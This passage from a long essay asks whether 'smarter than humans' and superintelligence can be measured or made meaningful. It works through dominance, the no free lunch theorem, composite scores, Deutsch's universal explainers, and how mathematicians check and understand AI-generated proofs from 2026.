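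Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He thinks "smarter than humans" has a meaning whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many, which he regards as an open question. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and other skills. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at all of these, so they are all better centre fielders than he is, however the skills are weighted.

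One mind dominates another on a list of tasks if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Neither a person nor a squirrel dominates the other, for example, because the squirrel is better at remembering where it buried its acorns and the person is better at many other tasks. But when one mind does dominate another, we can rank them without a common scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to dominance, since it requires a machine to outperform humans in "virtually all domains". Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. He is denying that a machine will dominate us, so he must understand what it would mean for such a machine to exist.

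A reader of Felten's post fairly objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them objectively, but may not understand intelligence as well. We don't, if the list has to contain the inner components of a mind. But we can list tasks that people care about, such as proving theorems, diagnosing diseases and running companies, without a theory of those components. The list has to be long, and machines don't strictly dominate people if people stay ahead on even one task. Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, so he and Kelly disagree more about the word "smarter" than about the coming years.

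The squirrel example also makes Kelly's conclusion less reassuring. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but this gives them no say in whether someone cuts down their tree. An AI might likewise remain worse than people at some things and still leave them with little control, depending on what those things are.

### Chollet and the no free lunch theorem

Kelly also holds that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialists, because every design involves trade-offs. In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet likewise wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and he cited a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, as proof. He argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialized for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He asked whether a newborn human brain, placed in an octopus's body at the bottom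 of the ocean, would survive more than a few days.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997. Roughly, they proved that if every possible problem counts equally, no method of solving problems does better on average than any other, including random guessing, because any advantage a method has on some problems is offset by worse results on the rest.

Coin tosses illustrate this. Three tosses can come out in eight ways, two of which begin with two heads. One of those ends in a head and the other in a tail. If all eight are equally likely, someone who predicts a head after two heads will be right half the time, and so will someone who predicts a tail. The same is true of any other opening and of longer sequences. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be a tail as a head, so nobody can learn anything about it from the earlier tosses.

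Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepts the theorem but denies that it tells us much about our own world, where the past is a guide to the future. Here, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is very likely to do it again. He compares four ways of predicting the tosses of a coin that may not be fair:

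- **A fixed rule** gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every toss. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, no method can beat it. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the rule never improves.
- **Laplace's rule of succession** learns the coin's bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next toss. That is 1/2 before the first toss, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails.
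- **A person** can also spot patterns in the order of the tosses. If a head and two tails keep repeating, Laplace's rule settles at about 1/3 for heads on every toss, while a person soon predicts each toss with near-certainty.
- **Solomonoff induction** considers every sequence that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The weight falls exponentially with the program's length. With enough data it can learn any pattern that a compact program can produce, but no real computer can carry it out in full, so it serves as an ideal.

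The fixed rule has only a small advantage even with the coin that suits it. The estimate from Laplace's rule gets to around 3/4 within the first dozen tosses of that coin and to around 73% after a couple of hundred, and the rule can do the same for a coin with any other bias. If the tosses are truly random, none of the flexible methods need do much worse than always saying 50-50. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the four from least to most general by how wide a range of our world's environments they handle well. People come third, and the fourth is more general than they are.

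This is a good answer to the argument from the theorem. However, it only ranks the methods by how general they are, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much more general a person is than Laplace's rule. A more general method also isn't better in every case, since the fixed rule does better on the first few tosses of the coin it was built for. Yudkowsky notes that this could matter if those tosses were very important to one's survival. It could also matter if each toss were a five-year clinical trial, because a specialist with the right knowledge built in would then have a large advantage for a long time.

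In reply to this kind of worry, Yudkowsky argues that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. He thinks it would hardly matter if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch in three days and became far better than any human. But AlphaGo Zero learned only Go, and a computer can easily play millions of games of Go against itself. Its success shows how quickly a machine can learn when practice is easy to get, but not how much of science or politics allows that kind of practice.

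He has a stronger reply to Chollet's octopus example. The part of the human brain that controls movement might fail in an octopus's body, but people sitting at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to drive cars and fly planes, which evolution never prepared them for. People have also walked on the Moon, so if human intelligence is specialized, its specialty is still broader than the octopus's.

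Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, defends the idea of no free lunch without relying on the theorem. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Anyone can define such a creature, but it could never evolve, because an adaptation that helps in one environment tends to hurt in others. Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

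One of Hoel's readers replied that the lack of a free lunch hasn't stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only once a design is so good that it can't gain at one thing without losing at another, and people may be a long way from that point. The reader compared this to speed, where nothing can go faster than light but machines can still be very fast by human standards. Hoel's superorganism also has to beat each environment's best organism, while a superintelligence only has to beat people. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now do well across multiple tasks, though he stands by his principle.

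Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues make a similar argument about resources in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. They doubt that one AI will be the best at both protein folding and laundry.

Their argument is sound if both systems have the same resources. But a system that divides 1,000 units of computing power equally among 100 tasks gives each task ten times as much as a specialist with one unit in total. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general system could match the specialists if it contained specialized parts and sent each task to the right one. A user would see a single system that does everything well. Yudkowsky had already told Chollet that it matters little whether such a system is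 one agent or a hundred, as long as it looks from the outside as if it is pursuing coherent goals.

### Scores and their rivals

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop Kelly's point about measurement more carefully. They argue against the idea that all intelligent beings fit, at least roughly, on one scale with "human level" as a landmark. They find three faults with this landmark.

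People revise their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. They once considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect, but stopped when computers mastered it. More recently, in May 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about the human level.

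It is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, finds it "extremely confusing" that many of his colleagues in AI deny that current models have general intelligence. He says in Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas* that the models' abilities are uneven, but that they are better than he is at a lot of things. He and his colleagues can agree about how a model performs on each task and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence.

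Finally, it is centred on humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so why aren't they the standard? Chilson and Schwitzgebel list some things that no person can do, such as detecting electrical fields in water, calculating a hundred digits of pi mentally, and dodging softballs while hovering in place. (The last of these is much closer to a fly's talents than to Einstein's, so Einstein doesn't dominate the fly either.)

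Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a composite score does not solve the problem. To build one, someone would sort all thinking into types of task, test a system on each type, decide how much each should count and combine the results. But they argue that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

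An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose there are only two tasks, and a person scores 10 on both. One machine scores 1,000 on the first task and 5 on the second. Another scores 1,000 on the first and 12 on the second.

| Way of combining the two scores | Person (10 and 10) | First machine (1,000 and 5) | Second machine (1,000 and 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 502.5 | 506 |
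| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 10 | 70.7 | 109.5 |
| Lower of the two | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The first machine is about 50 times as intelligent as the person by the average, seven times by the geometric mean and half as intelligent by the lower score. All three methods are reasonable. Using the lower score suits a job in which one serious weakness is enough to cause failure. So whether this machine is smarter than the person depends on the method chosen.

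The second machine dominates the person, so it comes out ahead by all three methods and by any other method that gives a higher total when both scores rise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival models therefore can't reverse the order, but they can give different sizes for the gap, which is a factor of 51 by the average, 11 by the geometric mean and 1.2 by the lower score.

The claim that an AI could be better than people at everything therefore still makes sense as a claim about dominance. So does "far better at everything", provided that the margin on each task is large by that task's own standard. Gawdat's billion and Son's 10,000 can't be understood this way, because dominance involves no multiples. Dominance doesn't support the spacing in Yudkowsky's drawing either. Even if Einstein dominated the village idiot and a future AI dominated Einstein, we couldn't conclude from that which of the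 two gaps was larger.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. When an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, they see a blind spot like the ones that make people fall for optical illusions, rather than the stupidity that a single scale would suggest. They conclude that we can't infer a lack of intelligence from one absurd mistake, or broad abilities from a high score on an IQ test.

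They also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the strangeness of AI. The second machine in the table has a very uneven profile, and its weakest ability is still better than the person's. A different architecture is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but it is little evidence about whether the weakest will stay below the human level.

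### LeCun and Hassabis

The same dispute became public in December 2025, after Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He said that people's view of themselves as general is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers his remarks and the response. LeCun had already made a similar complaint in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialized.

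LeCun's favourite example is chess, at which he says people "suck" because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is good only compared with other people. The best computers play much better than he does, and writing a program that does so is no longer particularly difficult.

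Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, as the no free lunch theorem implies. He considers a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. An idealized computer called a Turing machine can do this, and he thinks that human brains and today's large AI models approximate one. In response to the chess example, he said that people may not play perfectly, but that it is amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

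Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within these limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive the problems they can't handle.

Both men can be right, because LeCun is talking about the share of all possible problems that people can solve in practice, and Hassabis about what people could learn without practical limits. We can't infer from either claim how far AI could surpass people. LeCun's chess example is good evidence of headroom above human ability, at least in chess, because machines play far better than the best human.

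*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also quotes LeCun as saying that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent". One participant found this odd from someone who denies that AGI can exist, since most people would call such a machine AGI. Another thought the complaint was purely about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a similar goal for the field: an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that they can't. With enough time to learn, it could outperform people at every task they can do. A person can therefore reject the concept of general intelligence and still expect the kind of superiority that Felten described.

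### Arguments that do without a scale

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace disputes like this one to two views of intelligence. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover how it works, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common standard. Many researchers fall somewhere in between. Chollet is hard to place. His essay attacks the idea of general intelligence on pluralist grounds, but Oldenburg and colleagues treat the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the test he published in 2019, as a realist project.

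Their example of the disagreement is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest full of obstacles. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. A pluralist answers that "planning a path" is a description that human observers impose on the ant. More data about ants wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what counts as the same problem.

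Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If any way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligence, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist would do better to compare other properties, such as how innovative an agent is or how dangerous it is to other agents. But Hinton's comparison with chickens and Russell's with gorillas were already about danger to other agents. Pluralists tend to worry more about present harms, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, than about superintelligence. Their view of intelligence still allows for a system that is extremely dangerous to people, whatever they call the abilities that make it so.

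Giving up the single scale does weaken forecasts of speed. Ernest Davis, who questioned Bostrom's argument from brain size, also criticized him in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* for treating intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity. Bostrom's formula divides effort by difficulty to get the rate at which intelligence grows, and only a quantity can have a rate of growth. Bostrom can reply that this is a simplification, like his single line, but Davis's point is that the forecast of a rapid rise past the human level depends on it. If abilities improve separately, some may leap ahead while others stall for years, and AI need not pass people in a short period.

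On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Davis's paper and accept the basic criticism. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that it is not. They grant that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, that people can still "blow chimpanzees out of the water", and that a similar gap could open between AI and people. Yudkowsky made the same argument against Chollet in 2017, pointing out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. He wrote that anyone who didn't want to call that an intelligence gap could call it whatever they liked.

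This answers Kelly's claim that the comparison has no meaning. The difference between people and chimpanzees is real and enormous, and we can see it without an intelligence test for apes. It is a weaker answer to Davis, because we can't forecast how fast a gap will open if we can't measure it. Culture also accounts for some of the difference between people and chimpanzees, as Carlsmith's remark about a lone person without tools showed.

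Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with some of Chollet's essay, makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being smarter than anyone else. He thinks the focus on intelligence is a mistake, and he expects that an algorithm will soon reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, without that meaning very much. But humans have made significant progress in 200,000 years, and he argues that if someone could simulate a larger population of average people at greater speed, scientific discovery would accelerate. The number of people and their speed are ordinary quantities, so his argument avoids the dispute about scales of intelligence. It gives no reason to expect thoughts that people couldn't understand.

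The philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He replaces intelligence with two narrower capacities, G and H. G is any self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate. H is a capacity we care about, such as scientific ability, that rises when G rises by enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, that system can build one with more still, and so on. Unless something prevents this, G will grow enormously and H will rise with it.

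Most of what Kelly, Chollet and LeCun say doesn't undermine Chalmers's version, because it would work even if intelligence were a loose bundle of mostly unrelated skills, so long as two of them were connected in the right way. It still requires G to be a quantity, since a "proportionate" increase in G would otherwise make no sense, but how well a system designs AI should be easier to measure than how intelligent it is overall. The argument also depends on the link between G and H. If a machine became superb at designing its successors but remained mediocre at medicine or diplomacy, G would explode without improving those other abilities.

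## The case that people can understand anything a machine can

A machine could beat people at every task they care about and still have no thought that they couldn't follow, given enough time. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, believes that people could eventually follow any thought a machine could have. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people have crossed a threshold that flies and chimpanzees have not, and that there is no higher one. If he is right, nothing could ever be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a fly's.

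### Deutsch's threshold

Deutsch's argument starts with how people create explanations. They guess at what lies behind the things they see, criticize their guesses and keep the ones that survive. This is how they found out what stars are made of without visiting one. A fly has useful knowledge in its genes but can't ask why any of it works. Deutsch calls a mind that can create explanations a universal explainer, and he claims that such a mind can in principle understand anything that any mind could, a property he calls universality.

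Deutsch thinks that human thought jumped from being limited to being unlimited, and that computing machines made a similar jump. In the 1820s Charles Babbage designed a machine, the Difference Engine, to calculate mathematical tables. His later Analytical Engine, which he never finished, would also have chosen its next step based on earlier results. With enough time and memory, that addition would have let it carry out any computation. Today's computers are vastly faster, but they can't compute anything that the Analytical Engine couldn't have computed eventually.

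Deutsch expects artificial general intelligence to arrive the same way, in a jump. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, he contrasts this jump with chatbots' imitation of people, which comes in degrees and which he doesn't regard as a path to thinking. Genewein and colleagues instead describe machine intelligence as a continuum that runs through the human level and beyond.

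In his book, Deutsch also answers a version of the chimpanzee comparison. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper did for earlier generations. He argues that if no equipment could help, Rees must believe that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

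The last step needs more support. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, though it isn't supernatural, so there could be things we can't understand that still have an explanation another mind could grasp. Deutsch can answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers. But then his reply to Rees assumes this and can't also be evidence for it.

David Deutsch gave a further argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that any difference between a person and an AGI has to lie in hardware or software. If someone couldn't feel love, for example, because their brain lacked a part, a device that computed the right signals and chemical changes could replace that part and give them the ability. He concluded that people and AGIs have the same range. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected to the assumption that people can extend the memory and speed of their brains without limit.

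Another difficulty with this argument is that engineers could, in principle, attach equipment to a fly as well. If the equipment did all the physics, nobody would say that the fly had understood relativity, and the same goes for a person with a very large attachment. Extra hardware supports Deutsch's conclusion only if the person still does the understanding and uses the device like a notebook. That seems right for modest additions, but it is much less clear for a device that does a million times as much thinking as the brain it is attached to.

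### Computing a thought and understanding it

Computational universality, unlike explanatory universality, rests on a mathematical proof. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given that machine's description and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil can follow the same rules, so if an AI is a computer program, a patient enough person could work through every step it takes.

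Suppose the clerk does this for an AI that is proving a theorem. The clerk ends up with a correct proof but may have no idea what the theorem is about. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a similar story, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Searle was arguing that running a program isn't enough for understanding. His story is an equally good objection to inferring that people can understand whatever a machine understands from the fact that they can compute whatever it computes. An ordinary laptop is also universal in Turing's sense, and nobody thinks this makes it a universal explainer.

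Deutsch's defenders agree that the two properties differ. On LessWrong, alanf argues for Deutsch's position and points out that Deutsch separates several levels of universality. In alanf's view, if people ever learn to write an AGI, speed and memory won't limit what they can understand, so critics should say what else would.

One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* suggests some possible limits on human understanding. We can't wipe our brains and reload them, so built-in structures might constrain us permanently, such as the innate grammar that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed or the categories through which, according to Immanuel Kant, we perceive everything. Brains are also finite, as Goldfeder and colleagues pointed out in answer to Hassabis. "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity," the participant writes. These limits are only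 possibilities, and people have already got past some of their built-in expectations. Physicists, for example, use geometries that nobody can picture. Still, Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such limits, because it is about which computations a machine can carry out, not what a mind can grasp.

Even within computing, universal systems can differ greatly in how well they perform. Deutsch holds that people differ in what they know rather than in how intelligent they are. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that this confuses what a system could do in theory with how well it performs, as if all universal computers were equally capable. The clerk, for example, working at one step a second for eight hours a day, would take about 190 years to work through the 2 billion cycles that a computer chip completes in one second. Working through an hour of an AI's thinking would take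 the clerk longer than our species has existed.

### A proof of ten million steps

Reading a proof is much easier than finding one. If a machine produces a proof of ten million steps, a mathematician who reads one step a second for eight hours a day, with no days off, can finish it in about 347 days. A proof a thousand times as long would take about 951 years. In a 40-year career, the same reader could get through about 420 million steps, so any longer proof is out of reach in practice, even if the reader's mind is universal.

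A thousand people could divide the longer proof between them and finish within a year, but none of them would have read all of it. Mathematics already has a case close to this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

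But the number of steps overstates how hard the proof is to follow. Suppose the ten million steps divide into 1,000 lemmas, or intermediate results, of 10,000 steps each, and a computer has checked them all. A mathematician who spends ten minutes on the statement of each lemma needs about 167 hours, or 21 working days, to follow the argument. A good explanation might reduce it to a few ideas that take an afternoon to understand. Deutsch can therefore say that a huge proof often only means nobody has found the explanation yet.

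There may not always be a short explanation, and mathematical logic gives part of the reason. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether any given statement has a proof in a rich system of axioms. If a computable formula could take the length of a theorem and return an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could decide this by listing every possible proof up to that limit. So no such formula exists, and some theorems have only proofs that are enormously longer than the theorems themselves.

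This limits machines too, since some of those proofs wouldn't fit in the universe. But a machine that reads a million times faster than a person can deal with some proofs that are too long for us. Deutsch's best answer is that mathematicians don't have to stay within one system, and a new concept or axiom can sometimes make a proof much shorter. Nobody has shown that such a concept or axiom is always available.

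An idea might also be hard to understand because too much of it has to be considered at once, rather than because it is too long. Someone who saw a photograph through a pinhole, one dot at a time, could write down the colour of every dot and would probably still never recognize the face. Similarly, a mind that could consider hundreds of interacting causes at once might notice patterns that people miss when they take the same facts in sequence. The person with the photograph could easily solve the problem by plotting the dots on paper and stepping back. Graphs and equations do the same for many other things that are too big to see at once. Deutsch's position requires that some such remedy always exists, and it is hard to see how a person could ever identify a case where it didn't.

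### Better equipment or a new kind of thought

A related argument is that machines may have far more speed and memory than people, and many copies of themselves, but will use these advantages to do the kinds of thinking people already do. On this view, there would be no quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Vinge's dog, which would never have a human insight however fast it thought, is not a counterexample, because people already have whatever the dog lacks if Deutsch is right.

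Some of the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 fits this description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running 64 subagents in parallel, took under an hour to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for some 50 years. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom calls the proof short and elementary and says people could have found it in the 1980s. He suspects that a human would have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and given up, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. Scientific American likewise attributes a result from OpenAI's Astra model to "superhuman patience" and traces its key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019.

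People also supplied much of the strategy behind the year's most famous result. According to Quanta Magazine, the two AI-assisted teams that worked on blowup in the Navier–Stokes and related equations relied heavily on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that differed radically from the usual methods.

These examples can't show that AI will only ever recombine what people know. A machine that searches persistently would first solve the problems whose easy solutions people had overlooked, and Bloom thinks these are probably a small proportion of all open problems. Most human mathematics also recombines existing ideas. If new thoughts usually come about this way, a machine better equipped than people could produce a great many of them.

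Deutsch denies that systems of this sort are on the way to becoming universal explainers. In his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that an AGI would be a person. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies the same idea to language models, arguing that making them larger improves their pattern recognition without giving them explanatory universality. If this is true, systems that can't create explanations have solved problems that universal explainers worked on for half a century, and universality must be less of an advantage than Deutsch's readers might have thought. If it is false, his threshold gives no reason to think that only people have crossed it.

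### What people could do with the mathematics of 2026

The clearest case is matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that much of modern computing depends on. The school method for multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.807 in 1969, and later researchers got it to about 2.371. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it published another that the exponent can't go any lower.

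Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* illustrates the scale with grids of 1,024 rows and columns, for which the school method needs 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million. The November proof shows that every method needs at least half of *n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, which is about 3 million for grids of this size.

People could check these results even though they hadn't found them. Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, confirmed the exponent. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that outside researchers had re-proved the faster method. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI's October paper dealt with complex numbers, and that a separate proof reached the same exponent for every number system with the four usual operations.

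A fly can't recognize that Einstein is making a claim, let alone build a device to test it. People wrote Lean, and an expert can read through the small core program it uses to check proofs. So far, the relation between mathematicians and the best AI is quite unlike the one in Gawdat's comparison, even where the AI is far ahead.

Checking a proof isn't the same as understanding it, however. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, spent years studying what happens when players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 he proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially, which is much faster. An OpenAI system proved in 2026 that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) guessed that he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know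 why anyone would try this approach, what else it could prove or what it revealed about quantum information. He questioned ChatGPT for an hour and ended up frustrated, and he wrote that the existence of a Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof that fit Yuen's experience. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can verify. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has answered the Navier–Stokes question without really solving it. Their distinction doesn't depend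 on this demanding use of "solve".

Human mathematicians have had the opposite problem, of understanding a result without giving others a full proof to check. De Toffoli and Duede recall that William Thurston announced a major theorem in geometry with proofs so incomplete that some critics thought it blocked the field as much as it inspired it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes the best theorem of his career, which came to him one morning before his last invited conference talk. The proof felt obvious to him, but he only announced the result on a slide and never wrote the proof down, so nobody else could check it.

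Using a result requires even less understanding than checking it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly. Hundreds of computer science papers assumed it was true, but an OpenAI model disproved it. Anyone who relied on one of those papers can now discount its conclusion without reading the disproof, much as a pilot can rely on aerodynamics without being able to derive it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to explain why it failed.

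A result in the November paper separates these abilities further. While proving its main theorem, the model also proved a new limit on circuits that detect repeated items in a list. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the number of logic gates must grow at least as fast as *n*(log *n*)^*a*, where *n* is the size of the input and *a* is a positive constant. Earlier limits for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to *n*, and researchers had not improved on that since the early 1970s.

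OpenAI never announced this. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the result about matrices, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). He suggested that the chance of someone eventually settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field, might have risen from 1% to 5%. Williams can't yet explain exactly how the method works, but he calls it a "completely new framework" for thinking about the limits of computation.

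That description fits poorly with the claim that machines bring only patience and speed. It is less of a problem for Deutsch, who claimed only that people could learn any idea that was new to them. Teenagers now learn calculus, for example, which was once a new framework. Two people saw why the result mattered before they understood the method, though neither the company nor its model had pointed this out.

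### Any result, or all of them

Calculus got from Newton to teenagers because mathematicians made it easier to learn. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, describe how this usually happens in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. After someone solves a famous problem, mathematicians spend years giving talks, simplifying the argument and connecting it to other work, until it fits in a textbook. The medallists write that solving the problem is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. They warn that a rush of true-or-false answers from AI companies could damage this process, and that an AI's ideas would never fully develop without people to work on them.

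The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a similar worry. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now requires a video in which an author explains the work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would give "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what mathematicians have traditionally earned for proving open problems.

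Nguyen expects less trouble. He thinks standards of understanding have always changed, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs, and that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI produces. There are early signs that this works. Quanta Magazine reports that when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published an AI-assisted result in a form readers found hard to follow, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago did the computations needed to convince himself and wrote a clearer version.

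Engel's note made one result clearer, but earlier in the year OpenAI had released more than 700 pages of solutions and partial progress on 372 major problems at once. Perhaps people could understand any one of these if they worked on it for long enough. They might not have time to understand them all, especially as machines will keep producing more. Deutsch's argument, if it succeeds, shows that people can understand any single idea. They could still understand a shrinking share of what is known, and they would have to choose which parts to learn and take the rest on trust.

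In mathematics that trust can be well founded, since a program like Lean can verify a proof that nobody has understood. But people still need to be careful. In October, OpenAI had to withdraw three papers because of a sign error. Medicine and economic policy have no proof checker. A doctor can act quickly on an AI's recommendation for a patient only by trusting it, because waiting for a trial or looking for an explanation takes time.

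## What "a billion times smarter" could mean

If one mind does better than another at every task, we can rank them, but the ranking doesn't give us a multiple such as Gawdat's billion or Son's 10,000. A multiple requires a scale with units and a true zero. Several measures might provide such a scale, from IQ to a formula that covers every task a computer could set.

### Scratches, thermometers and planks

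In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. Its members could not agree on what "measurement" meant. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that to measure is to assign numbers by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Three kinds matter here:

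- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but the scratching test doesn't make it twice as hard.
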